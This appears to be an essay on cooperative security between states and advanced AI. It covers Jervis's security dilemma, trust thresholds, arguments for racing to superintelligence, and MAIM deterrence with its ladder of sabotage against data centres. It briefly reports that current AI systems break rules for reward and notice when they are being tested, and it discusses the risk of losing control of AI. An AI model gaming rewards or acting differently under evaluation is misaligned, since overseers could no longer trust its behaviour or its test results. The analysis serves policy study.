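# Cooperative security between states in an age of advanced AI

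## Self-help, the security dilemma and what AI changes

Under cooperative security, potential adversaries limit, disclose and jointly check their military means so that attacks become harder to prepare and all of them are safer. States more often rely on self-help, meaning their own arms and allies, because no higher authority will protect them. The attempts to replace self-help that are most relevant to artificial intelligence began in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Later attempts dealt with coal and steel in Europe, the nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil, Cold War arsenals and biological weapons, with very uneven results. The United States and China have held talks about AI since 2023, and researchers have drafted plans for a verified pause in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

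International relations scholars have debated for decades why such arrangements are rare and what makes them last. Most of their examples involve battleships and missiles. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI, though AI changes a few of the conclusions.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Anarchy, in this literature, is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them. Jebari and Adler (2025) point out in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that this does not mean chaos. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and keep most of them. Kenneth Waltz built the best-known theory of the subject on this condition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that fears attack has no police to call. States that neglect their defences tend to suffer for it, and others notice, so governments with very different ideals end up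 arming themselves and balancing against whoever is strongest. The argument does not assume that states are greedy, only that some state may turn dangerous and that nobody can say in advance which.

Steps that one state takes to be safer, such as buying arms, make other states less safe and frighten them into responding in kind. The first state then ends up where it started or worse off. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters.

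Jervis begins with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one man runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag but will leave his post if he doubts the others, and voicing that doubt makes desertion more likely. Between states the problem is harder, because a government that is content today cannot bind its successors, and because a state's precautions may themselves threaten others. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The Germans saw this danger, which the British tended to overlook. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if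 both did, and recommended building without considering the case in which neither side built.

Jervis traces the strength of the dilemma to two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival responds with one that is smaller still, and the arms race levels off. When offence has it, waiting is dangerous, wars look short and profitable, and governments have to act on ambiguous signs because clear ones would come too late.

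The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening others, and it gets some warning when a rival starts buying offensive weapons. Jervis's best example is the missile submarine. One side's missile submarines are poor weapons against the other's, so each side could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. Land-based missiles did not offer this reassurance, because the same missile could retaliate against a city or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike.

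These variables combine into four situations. When offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons can't be told apart, even a contented state behaves like an aggressor. When defence has the advantage but the weapons still can't be told apart, which Jervis thinks describes most of history, two states of roughly equal strength can usually find policies that leave both tolerably safe. When offence has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, peace is uneasy, but states get some warning of attack. When defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, the dilemma more or less disappears.

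Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these, largely because its leaders misjudged military technology. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but statesmen had watched Bismarck's quick victories and believed that whoever attacked first would win. Jervis writes that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. So the dilemma depends on what leaders believe about a technology, and they can be badly wrong about a new one.

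### Arguments for leaving self-help behind

The most cautious argument keeps nearly all of Waltz's premises. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that states are self-interested and have no authority above them, but argued that institutions still help them. Institutions provide information about what other states are doing, make cheating easier to notice, and keep the same governments dealing with each other long enough to make a reputation for keeping promises valuable.

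Waltz rejected this view in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), citing NATO, which outlived the Soviet threat, as evidence that strong states keep institutions going for their own purposes. Keohane and Lisa Martin had written that institutions make a difference in conjunction with the realities of power, and Waltz took this as an admission that their theory was realism after all. But he had expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War, and it expanded. He blamed American folly and added that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do. This is a large concession, because a powerful state that can ignore structural pressure for foolish reasons can presumably also ignore it for good ones. His objection still holds in a narrower form that is serious for arms agreements, which is that an institution will restrain its strongest members only as far as they want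 it to.

Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992). He argued that self-help is a habit states have built up through their conduct toward one another, not a consequence of anarchy, and that different conduct could build up something else. Jervis offers evidence for at least part of this, noting that after Hitler's rise Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. All European states lived under the same anarchy, but how a state saw another's new weapons depended on which state had them.

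Realists have two replies. Fiammenghi, in an article whose title calls Wendt's phrase "true in a trivial sense", disputes Wendt's claim that Waltz quietly assumed bad states in order to derive bad behaviour. The second reply is Waltz's argument that under anarchy any friendly state might later turn hostile, and that changes inside states, including the spread of democracy, do not remove that doubt. Wendt's theory can explain why some rivals stop fearing each other, but it is less useful to a defence minister who must plan for governments not yet in power.

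Research on habit helps explain why hostile relationships persist. In *The Logic of Habit in International Relations* (2010), Ted Hopf argued that officials mostly react to a rival's moves from routine rather than weighing each one afresh, and that this routine filters out evidence that does not fit. Friendship can become just as automatic, as it does in a security community, a group of states that no longer expect or prepare for war with each other. Western Europe is the standard example. If Hopf is right, a single generous gesture will change little, but having officials from both sides do the same routine work together every month may change more.

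In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler emphasize the role of leaders. They use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to see that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that one's own forces may be what it fears. Mikhail Gorbachev is the usual example of a leader who had it. Jervis gives an example of its absence. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a state planning aggression could object to the treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. On that view, any Soviet protest was proof of guilt. By the 1970s, opinion had shifted enough that 36 percent of American military officers in one survey thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive.

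Empathy can also lead states to misjudge an adversary. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis uses the case to show the harm that too much sensitivity to the security dilemma can do. This risk is why goodwill alone is a poor substitute for verification.

A last group of writers argues from the size of the danger. Nathan Sears, in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2020), argues that humanity's ability to destroy itself undermines the doctrines of national security and self-help, because no state can survive a catastrophe that destroys humanity. The historian Michael Bess makes a more practical case in *Planet in Peril* (2022). He considers climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI together, argues that no country can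 protect itself from them alone, and proposes that governments gradually abandon self-help by strengthening international institutions over decades.

Waltz's answer is that international politics remained a self-help arena even after nuclear weapons, perhaps the greatest change in the means of war in history. His evidence is hard to dispute, but it shows only that states kept relying on self-help, and they may have been lucky. Lewis-Jones (2025), who shares Sears's concern, concedes in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that governments will protect the species only if they see doing so as part of their national security. A common danger gives states a reason to stop relying on self-help, but they still need a way to do so that does not expose whichever state moves first.

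Some theorists expect anarchy to end. Jebari and Adler review several, including Daniel Deudney, who wants institutions that disperse control over the most destructive weapons without creating a world state, and Wendt, who in later work predicted a world state within about 200 years. Even if he is right, that forecast is of little use to governments that may have only a few years to deal with AI. Cooperative security has a more modest aim, which is to make anarchy less dangerous without ending it.

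### Collective, common and cooperative security

Three similar terms are often confused. Collective security is a promise by all members of a group to act together against any member that attacks another. The League of Nations was based on this idea. It doesn't require members to limit their weapons beforehand, but they must be confident that the others will act. Jervis remarks that if states had complete faith in such a promise, none of them would want an army. Members of an alliance such as NATO instead promise to defend each other against outsiders.

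Common security is the idea that adversaries can be safe only with each other, not against each other. The independent commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme made the idea well known with its 1982 report. Lewis-Jones borrows the distinction between "security with" and "security against" to explain how common security differs from NATO's kind of defence. The principle does not specify which weapons a government should give up or whom it should admit to its sites.

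Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner set out the idea of cooperative security in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, which the Brookings Institution published in 1992 (Perry and Carter both later became US secretary of defense). They compared collective security, the older approach of preparing to defeat an aggressor, to acute care, and cooperative security to preventive medicine. Cooperative security aims to stop anyone from assembling the means of large-scale aggression, through agreed limits on forces and enough openness for everyone to see that the limits hold. It relies mainly on consent and keeps a collective response in reserve for a state that breaks the agreement.

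That makes the approach attractive for a technology whose first use might decide a conflict. It also makes the approach depend heavily on verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement. Verification carries a risk, because an inspector who can confirm that a state is respecting a limit may also learn things that help an attacker.

### How much trust restraint requires

A simple game shows what these arrangements have to achieve. Two rival states each choose whether to arm or hold back. Each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms while the other holds back, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it alone holds back. The payoffs have the same order as in the stag hunt, so neither state wants to exploit the other, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

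Let *p* be the probability that the rival reciprocates. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than two thirds.

Now suppose the rival's lead could be decisive, so that showing restraint while the rival races is worth −4. The threshold rises to 86%, and few governments have that much confidence in an adversary. But suppose a mutual race is also dangerous in itself, because it could lead to accidents, war or loss of control. If it is therefore worth −2 instead of 2, the threshold falls back to 67%.

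| Situation | Both restrain | Arm against a restrained rival | Both arm | Restrain alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Misplaced trust becomes disastrous | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 86% |
| Racing becomes dangerous as well | 4 | 3 | −2 | −4 | 67% |
| Winning the race becomes dangerous too | 4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but the formula behind them is general. Call *L* the amount by which restraint alone is worse than a mutual race, and *G* the amount by which mutual restraint is better than getting ahead of a restrained rival. To choose restraint, a state needs confidence of at least *L*/(*L* + *G*) that its rival will do the same. AI makes misplaced trust more harmful, which increases *L*, but it also lowers the value of a mutual race, which reduces *L*. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and much of the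 disagreement about AI policy comes from different guesses about the answer. The last row adds the possibility that a state which wins the race cannot control what it has built. Getting ahead is then worth less, so *G* grows and 40% confidence is enough.

Governments can change these values as well as estimate them. Jervis argues that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what the other side does instead of guessing. It needs a long enough response window, which is the time between detecting a breakout (a secret or sudden move out of an agreement to gain an advantage) and the breakout becoming decisive. If early detection raises the value of being the only side to show restraint from −4 to −3 in the third row, the threshold drops from 67% to 50%. Inspection helps in this way even when it doesn't make the rival more trustworthy. Breaking one large bargain into many small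 ones has a similar effect, since each betrayal does little harm and the betrayer loses the gains from later bargains.

The table assumes that both states like mutual restraint best. If a government values dominance at 5 and mutual restraint at 4, and restraint alone remains its worst outcome, arming is its better choice at every value of *p*, so trust will not change its decision. If the mutual race then becomes the worst outcome, say −6, the stag hunt becomes a game of chicken. Restraint now pays only if the rival is likely to race, so each side has a reason to look reckless and make the other back down. Jervis warned that high costs of conflict encourage cooperation but also give leverage to whoever can credibly threaten disaster for both sides. Fear of AI will therefore not produce an agreement by itself if one government thinks the other is more afraid.

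### What AI changes

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three risks are that a rival overtakes the state that started the race, that the race triggers a war, and that humans lose control of the technology.

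Misplaced trust would be most dangerous if a rival could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state disarm or dominate the others. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a modest lead could grow very quickly. Some analysts fear that the leader might then learn to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. This would remove one of the stronger supports of nuclear peace, since the missile submarine was Jervis's model of a weapon that protects without threatening. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts it, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. These are good reasons for calm, but 1914 showed that mistaken beliefs about military advantage can themselves be dangerous.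 Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to use their weapons.

It is less clear whether such fears would lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, and attacking data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's leading systems were rapidly improving themselves. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which the two powers might fight over for other reasons.

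As armed forces automate with AI, commanders also have less time to find out whether an alarm is real, and a government under pressure may rely on a system whose faults it does not understand. Several nuclear states have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for the opposite choice, and a weaker state that fears losing its forces in a first strike has the strongest motive to follow it. In the trust example, this corresponds to a shorter response window, which makes the same inspection arrangement worth less.

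AI capability has no unit that governments can count, as they could count missile silos in satellite photographs. The tests that researchers use to measure it are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that this could lead to wars that both sides expect to win. An agreement may have to limit something more visible, such as compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI). Such limits may work only for a time, since better algorithms are likely to let more actors reach the same result with ordinary hardware.

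AI fairly clearly fails on Jervis's second variable, whether offensive capabilities can be distinguished from defensive ones. It is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and the same skill at finding flaws in software helps those who repair them and those who exploit them. An outsider who sees a large new data centre learns almost nothing about the owner's intentions. The balance of offence and defence remains in dispute, so AI belongs either in the worst of Jervis's four situations, where offence has the advantage, or in the more manageable one where defence does. A number of writers therefore want governments to favour AI that helps defenders, though nobody yet knows how far deliberate policy can shift the balance.

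Private companies build most frontier AI, a situation with no close parallel in the history of battleships or missiles. A government that promises restraint has to impose it on firms that compete with each other and sell the same product to hospitals and armies. A 2020 survey counted 72 research projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks), and several of the organisations behind them dismissed safety concerns. Firms also shape what governments believe about rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They judge that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing, but may start if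 Americans keep insisting that it is.

The risk of losing control of the technology is the largest departure from earlier arms races. Unlike a bomb, an AI system may come to pursue goals its makers did not intend. Present systems already break rules they can recognise when doing so earns reward in training, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. A far more capable system with the wrong goals would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, which lowers the value of winning in the last row of the table. Fearon is sceptical here too and asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

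Two states may fail to act cautiously even when advanced AI endangers both. Racing leaves less time for safety work and encourages secrecy, and the developer that takes the fewest precautions may win. Officials who believe that losing the race means certain ruin may instead accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI. The danger encourages cooperation only if both governments believe it is real and each believes that the other does too. AI may eventually help states cooperate by monitoring agreements or letting them make binding commitments that they cannot make now, but these uses remain largely speculative.

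### Five questions for any arrangement

The theory suggests what to look for in past and present attempts to replace self-help.

1. What did the parties restrain? A limit on something visible and clearly military is easier to keep than one on a general-purpose technology, and a limit on the wrong thing leaves the danger where it was.
2. How did they check it? This covers who did the inspecting and what they could see, and also what the inspected side feared they would learn.
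3. What answered cheating? Detection is of little value if the victim has no time to respond, or nothing to respond with.
4. What outside guarantee existed? An ally, a stronger power or an international body can reduce the cost of misplaced trust, though Waltz would ask why the guarantor should bother.
5. Who carried it at home? Governments change, and armed services and companies have interests of their own, so an agreement needs people inside each country who will defend it after the leaders who signed it have gone.

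## The self-help answer: keep the lead and deter rivals

A government will give up self-help only if cooperation makes it safer than it can make itself. Supporters of self-help have proposed two main strategies for advanced AI. One is for the United States to reach superintelligence first and use its lead to protect itself and set the rules. The other is for each great power to threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. Neither strategy requires trusting an adversary, which is much of their appeal.

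### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and feared it could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also thought a lead would help with safety. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) while its systems were improving fastest (quoted in Rendall et al.). A country only weeks ahead could not do this without risking its lead. In his account, Washington would use its lead to negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

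Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). As Katzke and Futerman (2024) recount in *The Manhattan Trap*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

American policymakers use the same language. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly do. Katzke and Futerman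 noted in 2024 that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

Even a cautious government can have reason to race, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. Washington considers those two outcomes equally bad. Building carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build, even though this puts everyone else's survival at a 10% risk too. It would wait if an agreement cut the risk from China below 10%, or if it put its own chance of keeping control below 80%.

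In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when neither side knows how capable the other's AI is. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which racing tends to undermine.

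The lead-first strategy is weakest in its last steps. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China will not attack while the United States pulls ahead. The United States must then intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm the country and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. It must also be willing to use its lead to improve safety, and the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. The lead may not last, since spies can steal a trained model, as they stole secrets from the Manhattan Project.

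### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would never let such a plan succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They point out that satellites would easily spot a huge government AI project, that missiles could reach it, and that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They are equally critical of a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

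In their alternative, a state that is falling behind has reason to stop the leader's superintelligence project, because the leader would either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. The leader knows this, and knows that AI projects are easy to disrupt, so it should hesitate to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

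The threat covers bids for dominance but not ordinary AI services. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

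A state that wants to stop such a project can climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, devices and internal messages.
2. It covertly steals model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), corrupts training runs or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
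4. It strikes those targets physically.
5. It widens the conflict, attacking many data centres or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they say they are not advocating attacks. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground, which could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike before the site was finished.

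Under both MAIM and nuclear deterrence, each side is safer because it remains vulnerable to the other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify data centres. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM works by pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

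| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or disables an AI project |
| Whether it will work | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Whether the responder must identify an attacker | Yes | No |
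| What counts as success | No nuclear war for decades | No destabilising project for some years |

### Why a trailing state might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) on preventive action. Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value and there is nearly always some settlement both would prefer. One possible reason is a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it has become stronger.

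Suppose two powers are in a dispute over something worth 100 points. Today each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer 20 points of damage, so fighting is worth 30 to each. Both would prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 30. Now suppose one is about to gain a decisive advantage, which will cut its rival's chance of winning to 5% and the damage it suffers itself to 5 points. Fighting would then be worth 90 to the leader, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 10. The trailing state attacks now because fighting is worth 30 and waiting is worth at most 10. The leader would gladly promise it 40 to prevent the attack, but nothing would hold the leader to that promise once it had the advantage.

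In this example, a preventive attack makes sense for the trailing state when the expected fall in its chance of victory (45 points) exceeds the damage it would suffer by fighting now plus the damage the leader would suffer by fighting later (25 points in total). If nuclear weapons raise the trailing state's damage from war today to 90 points, fighting is worth −40 and submission looks better. History partly fits this. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but never attacked it. An attack on a nuclear power's AI projects would make sense only if the attacker expected to keep the conflict limited, which is why the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder matter so much.

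In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AI would undermine nuclear deterrence, partly because a disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A worried state could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide warheads in the oceans. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, so even enormous AI-driven growth might not let one nuclear power conquer another. If governments accept this, much of the motive for preventive war disappears.

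They may not accept it, and 1914 showed how much such beliefs matter. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, observes that war requires a failure of deterrence as well as a motive. A state can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate or offer reassurance, but each has drawbacks. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may not deter a state that is already losing the race, since it has less to lose. Reassurance faces the commitment problem. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacks the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would need some way to check that it had.

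### Seeing and stopping a project in time

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that states will fear each other's AI projects, but question whether sabotage can control those projects. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. MIRI favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late. The same models that write ordinary software could start automating AI research, and other states might have very little time to respond. Capabilities also tend to improve together and keep growing after training, in ways that even developers fail to predict and that a foreign government relying on spies would find harder still to follow.

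A developer can also approach the line gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should act if the United States moves toward superintelligence in small steps. That question has since become harder to answer. Rendall and colleagues report that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI, so a rival would have to judge when that work had become fully autonomous.

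Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested where that threshold lies. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. A country knows when its power grid has gone down, but a rival's AI may gradually do more of the research without any visible event.

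Sabotage might also do too little damage, because developers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere.

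In a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise what may be the most damaging objection. A threatened state loses its project whether it gives the project up or carries on and is sabotaged, so if that is the only penalty, it might as well carry on. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would take the contest to the most dangerous levels of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. Threats tied to the riskiest methods may push the state toward safer ones, it will have to spend resources protecting itself, and a refusal to negotiate will reveal its intentions. That seems right, but it is a more modest claim than the stalemate in the original proposal.

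The threat must also be believable. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would be taking a large risk even with an attack short of missile strikes. Covert sabotage carries less risk of retaliation because the victim may not know who did it. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends sabotage that looks like ordinary software faults, and also recommends that each step of escalation send a clear message. These aims conflict because a victim that mistakes an attack for a bug won't know it is being warned to stop.

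Delaney later assigned a probability to each step of the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. These figures are personal guesses, but they show how a chain of plausible steps can still lead to an unlikely outcome. A 25% chance is also high enough for governments to prepare for such a confrontation.

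### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take a different approach. They grant the assumptions behind the lead-first strategy and argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it requires a way around nuclear deterrence.
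2. Governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do to the balance of power.
3. A rival's project therefore threatens their survival, and they may risk a limited war to stop it.
4. A system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control, and a sudden leap would leave them little time to learn how to control it.
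5. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions too.
6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but that is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rival might think it can win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because the lead disappears if rivals can steal the technology, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

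Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the trust formula introduced earlier, a state then needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back in order to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead, it would need 50%. They are right that restraint remains possible even when states prefer it only mildly, but restraint is then far more fragile.

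The easiest way for an advocate of racing to resist the argument is to deny, as Fearon does, that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. If that is right, much of the danger of war disappears, but so does the most urgent reason to race, leaving a case for the broader technological lead that the United States already pursues. A rival might also understand the danger and still not attack. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let Americans make the breakthroughs and follow quickly, expecting to put them to better use. A state with that plan would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to destroy them.

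States may also not prefer mutual restraint. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States may not want to give up the chance of dominance, and a government that values winning above all else will race however much it trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspection would expose military and economic secrets. If they are right, states could agree that racing is foolish and still lack a safe way to stop. The trap argument works against anyone who expects both a decisive advantage and a safe race, but it doesn't solve the problem of verification.

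### Whether China is racing

Both self-help strategies depend on what the rival is doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that Americans largely created the story that China is racing, but China could be racing anyway. Rendall and colleagues therefore also look at China's conduct, and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

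There is some evidence on the other side, but it shows only that China is a determined competitor, not that its goal is superintelligence or a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Abecassis sees a clear Chinese intention to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and in 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind in AI. A country that wanted to benefit from AI in factories and weapons would behave in much the same way, and for a while so would a fast follower or a government that had secretly decided to race.

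The public evidence therefore favours Rendall and colleagues but doesn't settle the matter. If they are right, MAIM is somewhat less convincing, because a China that doubts superintelligence is coming would have little reason to threaten war over it.

### The cooperation inside MAIM

A state acting alone can spy on a rival and prepare sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM need more than this, including verification and enforcement. The two sides must talk so that each knows which projects the other would attack and what an attack would mean. Both must also leave their data centres open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe the alternative, in which the United States fortifies its projects, conceals their progress and threatens massive retaliation. If one side did this, the other would have to strike early or give up the threat of sabotage.

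Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would support MAIM, so that rivals could see into American projects and disrupt them without missiles. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous model weights away from terrorists. A laboratory would need defences strong enough to stop a well-funded criminal group but weak enough to let Chinese intelligence in, and that balance would be hard to maintain as attackers' skills improve.

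Inspection would let states distinguish a data centre running a recursion from one running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, and they also mention joint off-switches. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept such measures. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a well-aimed threat. Under such a threat, a state with nothing to hide might admit inspectors to avoid an attack, or it might keep them out because their reports would help an attacker choose targets.

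Abecassis would move the red line back to making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute, which outsiders can observe more easily, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI. States could then use sabotage to respond if a rival broke out of an agreement, and they would have more time to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades either. They hope it will give way to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. Threats might bring governments to negotiate, but the governments would still have to solve the commitment problem before either side could rely on the result.

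## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

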